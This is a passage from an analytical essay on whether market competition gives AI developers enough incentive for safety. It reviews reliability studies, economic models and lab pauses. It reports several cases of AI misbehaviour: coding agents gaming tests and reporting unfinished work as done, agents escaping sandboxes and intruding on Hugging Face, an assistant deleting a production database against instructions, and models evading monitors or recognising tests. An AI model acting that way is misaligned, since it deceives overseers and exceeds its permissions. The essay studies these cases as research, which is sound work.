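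These results suggest that the performance tax is often positive but small enough that better methods can reduce it. They provide little evidence about development cost or delay, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Do buyers pay for reliability?

Reliability is the part of alignment that customers notice most, and they do want it. In a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI developer Anthropic, unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Christiano and Critch disagree about how far this demand will advance alignment research.

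Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite that study and test whether developers have responded. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Each model attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail.

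Part of the reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the score for a task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, one that succeeds half the time gets 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five gets 0.36. Over 24 months in which accuracy rose quickly, overall reliability improved only a little. The models became hardly more consistent, though they got better at estimating how likely they were to be right, and the newest ones were less likely to break rules, for example by making unauthorised changes to a booking.

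The three developers' best models were similarly reliable, perhaps because buyers don't reward consistency enough for anyone to invest in it, or because every developer is trying to improve it and none knows how. Rabanser and colleagues' data can't show which explanation is right. They note that coding assistants became popular despite their faults because programmers check the work before using it. Buyers may accept unreliable systems while they can check the work, and pay more for reliability once agents act alone.

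Prices offer some evidence that buyers pay for more than test scores. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of language models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of them, and through Microsoft's cloud service. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark results. They still handled less than 30 percent of the text on OpenRouter. Many buyers were therefore paying roughly ten times as much for reasons the benchmarks don't measure. The reason may be reliability, but it could also be speed, privacy or habit.

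Buyers can discipline a developer only if they are willing to leave it. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop where Fradkin's group presented its findings, says that demand for a new model rarely comes from other developers' customers. This is despite frequent changes of leader on OpenRouter, where the most used model usually kept its position for just a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. In the Microsoft data, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their work to one. A developer whose systems became less reliable might therefore keep its existing customers for some time.

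Buyers who reward one kind of quality may get less of another. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of training that raises a model's mathematics scores but also makes it hallucinate more. Customers who choose models by their mathematics scores encourage this kind of training, and with it more hallucination.

### Wages as a restraint on AI agents

Markets might restrain a badly aligned system even if nobody can buy a better one. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a November 2026 paper by Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements, models how this could happen. In the model, each firm owns some AI capacity and lets an AI agent divide it between useful work and an unauthorised task. For example, a software firm's agent might use computing power to pass performance tests without producing good software.

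The agent gives weight to its firm's expected profit and to its score on the unauthorised task. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to that score than the one before. The owner knows all this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

Suppose that every agent starts to divert more. Firms now have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers at the current wage. The number of engineers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms want to employ all of them again. Cheaper engineers make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Because each agent cares partly about profit, it now loses more by diverting another unit, so it diverts less than it would have at the old wage.

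In one of Pinter's illustrations, output is proportional to a^0.2, where a is the amount of useful AI. If agents divert half of the capacity, output and wages both fall by 13 percent, and the profit from one more useful unit rises by 74 percent. Most of this rise comes from the scarcity of useful AI, because each additional unit adds less output than the one before. If wages had not fallen, the profit would still have risen by 59 percent.

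An agent diverts nothing if it gives the unauthorised score little enough weight. Its goals are still wrong, but acting on them costs too much profit. This is a point in the market's favour, since a developer would not need to align a system perfectly to get acceptable behaviour from it.

For the mechanism to work, though, the agent has to know what engineers cost, foresee whom the firm will hire, and change its behaviour accordingly. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about profit because its firm's revenue pays for its computing power. But if a coding agent games tests because its training rewarded passing them, a fall in engineers' wages gives it no reason to stop.

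### How shared risk produces two outcomes

The restraint weakens if diversion endangers the whole economy. In the model, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity in total. Pinter mentions the intrusion into Hugging Face as a reminder that an agent's unauthorised actions can reach beyond its own firm.

A common loss cuts profits but leaves the agent's unauthorised score alone. An agent gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the income from the software. Let m be the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for the danger. The agent diverts capacity up to the point where

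m × (profit from one more useful unit) = gain in score from one more diverted unit.

When agents divert more, the danger rises and m falls. Useful work is then worth less to each agent, which gives it a reason to divert still more. If this effect is strong enough, the same economy can settle in either of two very different states. Pinter's illustration, in which a common loss destroys 99 percent of output, has these outcomes:

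| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Output before any loss (100 with no diversion) | 99 | 66 |

Which of them occurs depends on what agents expect. An agent that expects the others to divert little expects its firm to keep most of its profit, so it gains from doing useful work. If it expects them to divert a lot, it sees almost no profit to protect and may as well chase its score. A third solution, at 35 percent, is unstable because agents that expected slightly more diversion than that would divert even more than they expected.

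The agents do far worse in the high-diversion outcome by their own measure, which combines profit and score. They face a coordination problem in the strict sense, much like the developers in the assurance game. The existence of two outcomes depends on the agent's score being safer from disaster than its firm's profit. If a disaster would cut both by the same proportion, the risk of one would no longer make the agent favour diversion.

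### When a charge on AI capacity helps

Pinter then lets owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner foresees how its own agent will behave but treats wages and the danger of a common loss as given, since one firm is too small to change either. When all firms expand together, they bid up engineers' wages. This reverses the wage mechanism, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expected. The extra diversion increases the danger of a common loss, which encourages further diversion.

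An economy with one sector can therefore install too much AI. In Pinter's example, firms install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. At the level firms choose, one more unit costs 0.200 and people gain only 0.141, in the same units of welfare. A small cut by every firm would make people better off, but no firm gains by cutting alone.

The answer can change with two sectors. In Pinter's numerical example, a final product combines software with consumer devices. Software agents divert 61 percent of their capacity, and device agents only 0.25 percent. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then becomes more profitable for software agents, and they return some of their capacity to it. Diversion falls more among software firms than it rises among device makers, so total diversion falls. Device makers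 don't take this benefit to the rest of the economy into account, so they install too little AI.

This is why a charge on AI capacity can do good in one sector and harm in another. The figures below show how fast total diversion and human welfare change as a small charge is introduced, with the revenue returned to households.

| Where the charge falls | Total diversion | Human welfare |
|---|---|---|
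| Software | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.256 | +0.022 |

Charging software firms shrinks the sector that diverts most and moves a little investment into devices, whereas charging device makers shrinks the sector whose growth keeps software agents at work. A regulator that could not tell the sectors apart would still do some good by charging both, and a common charge raised welfare in all 27 versions of the example that Pinter tried. But the gain is modest. A common charge of about a tenth of the cost of installing another unit benefits people as much as a 0.047 percent rise in consumption. The case for encouraging device makers disappears if buyers can easily substitute devices for software, because plentiful devices then add too little to the value of software.

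In a further version of the model, owners can pay to check on their agents, for instance with hidden tests that are hard to game. Market competition still does not reliably lead to the right amount of checking. When all firms check more, output and wages rise, which makes useful work slightly less rewarding and undoes part of the improvement. But people are better off if all firms move a small amount of money from new capacity to checking at the same time.

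Nobody has measured how large any of these effects are. Pinter estimated parameter values by asking four language models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Each model gave three sets of answers. With their central answers, agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and the high-diversion outcome cannot occur. But two of the models' 36 scenarios imply a much higher chance of a common loss, about 68 percent in one and 83 percent in the other. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory and notes that low diversion was largely an input to the calculation. The answers also come from the same kind of system as the agents being studied.

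### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Pinter's firms own their AI capacity, but many companies build products on a model they rent from a developer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one developer and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer first decides how much safety training to give the model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. After that, the agencies can add their own safety training and compete for travellers.

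A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it win customers from the others. Because the agency ignores what the others lose, it spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose there are five agencies with fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and that doubling the safety data halves the accidents that more data could prevent. Under Tsoy's formulas, each chatbot then gets 53 percent more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. That is still about 3 percent less than would maximise the combined gains of firms and consumers, even though this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

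More competitors do not necessarily make the chatbots safer. In the same example, the excess over the industry's choice is 53 percent with five agencies and 15 percent with two. But going from two agencies to five cuts the safety data behind each chatbot by 17 percent, because each agency sells less and so gains less from an improvement.

The provider, by contrast, invests too little. Its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, but it collects only the part of the benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. Suppose it charges a fixed subscription and captures half of the gain, and the benefit of its general-purpose data to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the amount of data. As long as the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider invests a quarter of what would be best for the whole chain. If it charges by use, it invests even less. Together, the agencies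 would be willing to pay for more training, but each negotiates its own fee separately.

A frontier developer is in the provider's position, so the shortfall occurs in the part of the chain that matters most for dangerous capabilities. Tsoy also limits the model to lower-impact errors that steadily decrease with more data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

### Failures that customers do not notice

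When an AI system gives bad travel advice, angry travellers complain to the agency that uses it. Markets punish failures like this because customers come across them in ordinary use. Other failures are harder to notice, even for buyers who test what they buy.

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild an interactive web table as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can reuse. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behavior, which ran on a demonstration page. In six runs where the agents couldn't access them, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the tests.

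In another 12 runs, the agents could use the tests as they worked but saw only the tests' names and results. Eleven of these runs passed at least 221 tests. But in seven of the 12, at least one of the library's four main parts was missing or did nothing, because the agent had put the working code into the demonstration page. The team confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. In one case, disabling a part left the score unchanged, whereas disabling the corresponding part of a sound library made 12 of 29 tests fail. Eighteen runs with two agents are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a buyer's own test can reward the wrong product.

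That buyer would discover the fault when they tried to reuse the library. Some failures are even easier to catch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 coding jobs that agents had got wrong. In at least 43 of them, the finished work failed a test that the agent's own test output had last recorded as failing, so a customer who read the records would have had a warning.

Markets reward developers less for preventing rare failures, because most customers never experience them. Suppose a fault occurs once in every million tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a year has about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it that year, and will pay very little to avoid it. If all customers together run ten billion tasks, the fault occurs about 10,000 times. Publicity can make up for some of this. Rabanser and colleagues mention an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted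 a customer's production database despite instructions forbidding it, and many potential customers learned of the incident from the news. But publicity comes only after a failure, which is too late if the failure ruins both the developer and its customers.

Delay weakens the market's response further. If the leading model changes every few months, customers may have moved to other models years before a bank finds a flaw that an agent left in its software. The flaw could still damage the developer's reputation if the bank can work out which system wrote the code.

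Customers cannot reward a developer for removing a concealed fault unless they can see the difference, and the improved system may even look worse. In one run by Ma and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a real library without running the tests, and the library passed 161 of them. In another run with the same model, an agent passed 221 tests and reported the job done, but it had not built a library.

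## Does the conduct of AI developers fit the argument?

A developer may take too little care because its rivals would overtake it if it took more, because it does not know how to make its system safer, or because it believes the system is already safe enough. The economic argument holds only if pressure from rivals explains a good part of what developers do. Any of the three reasons could lead to the same accident, but a developer would behave differently in other circumstances depending on which one applied.

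| Explanation | If every rival slowed down | After a frightening accident of its own | With no rivals at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure from rivals | It would slow down too | It would change little until its rivals did | It would be careful |
| Lack of knowledge | It would gain time, but might not solve the problem | It would take more precautions, and some would fail | It would still have accidents |
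| Belief that the risk is small | It would keep going | It would slow down by itself | It would still be careless |

Nobody can check the last column, because every frontier developer has rivals. All three explanations can also apply to the same company. A developer in a hurry has less time to learn how to make a system safe, and its managers have a motive to believe reassuring test results.

### A race between pairs of players

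Few experiments test directly whether people cut safety to win a technological race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing one other company to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average.

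The player who got further won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In a race of nine rounds, the rules give one player these expected earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Both always unsafe |
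|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the players face no dilemma. At 60 and 90 percent, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones, but a player who can limit unsafe play to a single round still wins the whole prize at little risk.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players were no safer at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent; the difference was only about 0.03 standard deviations. This may be partly because a single unsafe round was worth almost as much at 90 percent as at 60, as the table shows. Players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they were unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing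 the early data, and players in it were unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

The main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The odds that a player would be unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. At the upper end, a player with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe after a safe choice would have about a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. The method the researchers had registered beforehand allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. With that method, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

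The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and was not significant in another. In simpler versions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe.

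Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition makes people act less safely than they would alone. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which leaves out the harm to others that the economic argument depends on. The design does rule out two of the explanations, since players knew the exact risk and could choose to be safe at any time. The experiment shows that many people will gamble against a rival when the rules reward it, but not whether AI companies face such rules.

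### A promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests and restricts its most dangerous models. In a passage quoted by AI News, OpenAI says that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rest of the industry's.

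Pressure from rivals explains this clause better than a lack of technical knowledge or a belief that the danger is small. A company would have no use for permission to drop a safeguard it did not know how to build, and if it thought the danger was small, it would not need a rival's lapse as a reason to drop one.

The conditions are looser than they look. If OpenAI only has to stay ahead of the industry, its minimum standard falls whenever the industry's does. And once a rival has released a dangerous system, one more adds less to the overall risk, so each release makes the next easier to justify. But with the clause, OpenAI also warns rivals that it may match their lapses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the prospect of such a response keeps firms to the safe pace.

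OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework in force when it issued the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical.

### Calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".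 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a classic prisoner's dilemma.

Signing such a letter requires little sacrifice, and this one asks for tools rather than an immediate slowdown. OpenAI's statement on the letter, which appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A company that would have hurried anyway could also use its competitors as an excuse. Still, people who thought the danger was negligible are unlikely to have signed, and some of the signatories run the research.

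Resigning is a greater personal sacrifice than signing a statement. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces his announcement and a reply from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

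Days later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet. According to Smith, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis quickly agreed.

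The plan has three steps, and Anthropic took only one of them on its own, by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The other two steps, which include limits on the speed of development, depend on agreement among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. A developer that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy and staff time, but it need not become slower than its rivals. Amodei also says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic divided the steps much as a company would if it feared its rivals.

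*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause in coordination with other labs, though agreement might be hard to reach. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), Altman accepts that a shift towards safety will have a cost and says it will be worth it.

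But developers have financial reasons to hurry. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs figure of more than $7 trillion in AI spending over five years. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, which they would have to justify with better and better models. Even a monopolist that had invested this much would have a reason to hurry, because it would want to start selling soon to cover its bills. Companies with rivals risk losing customers in the meantime, for example to the cheap open models Mills mentions.

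### OpenAI pauses alone

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI slowed down alone within three weeks of Axios writing, in late July, that no single lab could risk doing so.

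OpenAI had two reasons for a pause: its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a new model called Astra showed signs of reaching the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It did not wait for Anthropic, its closest rival. Four days earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards, described in a 186-page report, made a pause unnecessary.

In a further pause, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. The pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that it had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

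If pressure from rivals were the whole explanation, OpenAI should have changed little until its rivals did. But by August its own experience had changed. It had seen its agents attack another company, and it knew that its next model might be better at such attacks. This fits the belief explanation well, because a developer should slow down when it finds out that it has underestimated a danger.

However, the accident changed OpenAI's incentives as well as its beliefs. The company was preparing to sell shares, and lawsuits were a foreseeable risk. It was also losing staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. A company that cared only about profit might have paused for those reasons alone.

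### What a short pause costs

OpenAI described the August measures as bringing "great cost and delays", but quantified neither. The delays seem to have done little harm to sales. By 11 September the company had launched Astra, and usage was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui reported.

Gan's figure of about 2.75 percent of a lab's stake for each month gives a rough idea of how much a lab loses by falling behind in the race. Falling behind by 11 days, the length of the second pause, would reduce the stake by about 1 percent. A lab would gain from such a pause if the pause raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 percent to anything above 91 percent. At the same monthly rate, a year's delay would reduce the stake by about a third. Even a lab in a fierce race could therefore accept a short pause, but not a long one.

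The lasting precautions may cost more than the pauses did. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or testing, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power those activities need. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, whereas the monitoring continues as long as the company trains models. The monitoring also uses chips while OpenAI does not have enough for its customers.

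The pauses refute the claim that competition makes it impossible for one developer to slow down. The economic argument is only that developers provide less safety than they would choose together, which is compatible with a few weeks of restraint. But this argument would be untestable if it were compatible with any amount of care. Its supporters need to compare what a developer does alone with what it would choose for all developers.

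Amodei gave such a comparison in November. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei says this is much shorter than the 60 days or more that the essay proposes for the whole industry. Anthropic is thus willing to wait less than a quarter as long alone as it would under a common rule.

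This is one of the clearest signs of competitive pressure in any developer's conduct, though it is only one company's choice. Amodei may have picked the longer figure with less careful companies in mind. The restriction is also mild, because it applies to only one kind of research and Anthropic can still sell the model during those 14 days. A company that waited 60 days alone, or kept its best model off the market for a year while its rivals released theirs, would be much harder to reconcile with the argument.

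### Competition for researchers

Competition can also push developers towards safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it has been part of Anthropic's strategy since the company began. Safety methods spread when one company publishes them, and good practices attract good staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Amodei writes that other companies almost always take much more interest in a practice once a few recruits have done this.

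The mechanism is plausible because researchers who train models know whether their company skips its own tests, which customers cannot see, and can leave for a rival if it does. Frontier developers depend on a small number of such researchers. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was among those who left the company in 2026. If Freedman is right, OpenAI's fear of losing more researchers contributed to the August pause.

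Most of the evidence comes from Amodei, who has an interest in the conclusion. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. If so, the company is not the pure profit-maximiser that most formal models assume, which is a reason not to apply those models too literally. The essay still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and Amodei concluded in the autumn that the race to the top needed help from legislation.

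Researchers who leave over safety concerns may also change less than they hope. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the companies continually discuss internally whether to stop. When the most worried people resign, the people left to make that decision are, on average, less worried.

### Misjudged danger

Developers do not generally think the risk is small. Smith cites a 2024 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was between 15 and 20 percent, although the median was much lower. But a developer who thinks AI is dangerous can still misjudge the danger of a particular system or procedure.

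Before the intrusion, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered most dangerous, such as large training runs and its own staff's use of its best models. It acknowledges that it did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. It knew how to do so, because it was already monitoring other activities, and it extended the system within weeks of the intrusion. A mistaken ranking of dangers partly explains the gap, and the computing power that monitoring takes may explain the rest, but nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

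As the number of developers grows, so does the chance that at least one will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one, even if none of them cares about winning. If five developers independently test equally dangerous systems, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. An outsider might then blame competition for an honest mistake.

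OpenAI and Anthropic could also have disagreed honestly in August. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after staff accidentally gave them an internet connection. Anthropic concluded that its safeguards were enough, while OpenAI decided to pause. They were judging different models, so both could have been right. Amodei maintains that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If that is true, whether Anthropic develops AI at all depends on this belief, and competition affects only how fast it does so.

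### Precautions that did not hold

Developers also say they do not know how to make their most capable systems safe. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Outlook Business reported. He hoped for more voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards. Hubinger said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

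The second escape at OpenAI supports them. In August the company strengthened its sandboxes, cut off more of its systems from the internet and expanded its monitoring, but in September an agent still got out of a sandbox. OpenAI had warned that the work was unfinished, so the agent may have exploited a gap that the company already meant to close. But OpenAI had spent the summer paying for safety and still had to stop again, which suggests that it did not know how to contain its agents and was not merely unwilling to pay for safety.

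Meta also reported similar failures in its internal tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, including attempts to create false online identities. All but two involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic has long had a reputation for being more cautious than OpenAI, so greater caution does not seem to have prevented the problem.

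Lack of knowledge and pressure from rivals may have combined to end the September pause. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described this as a goal, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability and makes the same rigour hard to achieve. OpenAI's pause ended three days later, though a company with no rivals could have waited until it knew how to write a safety case.

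## Why do technical researchers say the economic framing misses the main difficulty?

Many technical researchers accept that competition makes AI more dangerous, but they object that nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, and that neither a tax nor a treaty would provide a method. Even a company with no rivals, which could wait until it knew how to make its next model safe, might have to wait a very long time.

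### One developer with no rivals

Suppose again that a single developer has no rivals and would bear every loss its systems caused. If it could align a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost everything, then bad incentives explain most of the danger. Otherwise, much of the danger would remain even after governments had corrected every incentive.

Both conditions matter. A monopolist that bore only part of the harm would still spend too little on safety, so an accident at such a company would not show that the technical problem was hard.

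Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early answer in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He would have settled for a powerful system that completed one enormous engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he claimed that researchers were not on course to achieve even that.

Yudkowsky's main reason is that engineers learn from failures, and nobody would be left to learn from a failure that killed everyone. Aircraft designers can study a crash and change the design, and AI developers train a model by correcting it when it goes wrong. With a system able to kill everyone, developers have to do this while it is too weak to be dangerous, and rely on the training still working once it is stronger. Yudkowsky doubts that it would, because a more capable system has more options and some faults may appear only late. For example, a system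 capable enough to recognise a test may behave well during it because it has inferred what its developers want to see.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a team can try again after failing. If each attempt to align a dangerous system had a one-in-ten chance of working, a team that could fail safely would have an 88 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, while a team whose first failure was fatal would have only a 10 percent chance of success.

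Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He guesses that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. But researchers without the textbook face a deadline and must succeed on their first dangerous attempt. The lone developer has no deadline but still gets only one attempt, and Yudkowsky says that this alone would be a grave threat to humanity.

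One reply is that rivals matter more to Yudkowsky's argument than the thought experiment suggests. He rejects building only weak, safe systems because another developer would build a dangerous one within months. For the same reason, he thinks somebody needs an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else. A lone developer would not need such an AI and could stop at a level of capability it knew how to control, sell useful products and study them for decades. It would be in danger only if it chose to go further before it was ready. Learning how to control more capable systems is a technical problem, but rivalry makes it urgent.

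Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the most pessimistic view of the technical problem, but they still call for collective restraint. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but say that governments could avert this with a sufficiently aggressive policy response.

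Researchers can think well of today's models and still worry about superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future systems. He asked whether he would rather see the values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, or those of an average person realised after long and careful reflection. He found it a close call and would probably have picked the model.

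Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence but that he believed it was trying its best, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic has plenty of money and its own frontier models to study, so this is good evidence that a large and sincere effort has not been enough so far. It is weaker evidence about a developer without rivals, because Anthropic has always had them and nobody knows what its researchers would have learned in 20 unhurried years.

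Christiano is a little more hopeful. Interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expected better grading of models' work to help for the next few generations, but he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. If three independent methods each had a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 78 percent. But the methods may not be independent. If all three relied on tests that a clever system could recognise, they would fail together, and the chance would stay near 40 percent. Christiano hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves while they improve one another.

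Economics may also help explain why so little is known. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has worked on supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One approach uses weaker, trusted models to help people check stronger ones. Greenblatt told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that the basic methods had worked better than he expected, but that less effort had gone into developing them than he had hoped. If he is right, the ignorance is partly what economists would predict for a public good, since too few people have had a reason to pay for the research.

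The pace of development affects whether such methods can work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* says that using each generation of AI to align the next might succeed if progress is slow and coordinated enough. A long chain has to be very reliable at every step. If each of ten steps worked 95 percent of the time, the whole chain would work about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent a step, it would work about 90 percent of the time. More time at each step could improve reliability that much, if researchers knew what to check.

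The essay expects the plan to end with developers unsure whether they have aligned the system. They would then have to either release it and risk being wrong or keep it off the market. A developer with a rival close behind would find it harder to wait than the lone developer would, even with the same evidence.

### A risk that money cannot remove

In the original example of the externality, each $1.4 billion of safety spending halved the risk, so enough money could make it as small as anyone liked. Technical critics would reject that assumption. A version with a floor on the risk represents their view better. Let s again be spending on safety in billions of dollars, and let the probability of a catastrophe be

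P(s) = 0.08 + 0.02 × e^(−s/2).

With no spending, the risk is 10 percent, as before. But money can remove only two of those ten percentage points, because nobody knows how to remove the other eight. Even two may be optimistic, since Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training under current methods can make an agent better at evading its monitor, and so less safe.

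A catastrophe would still cost the developer $100 billion and society $10,000 billion. The developer wants to minimise

s + 100 × P(s) = s + 8 + 2e^(−s/2).

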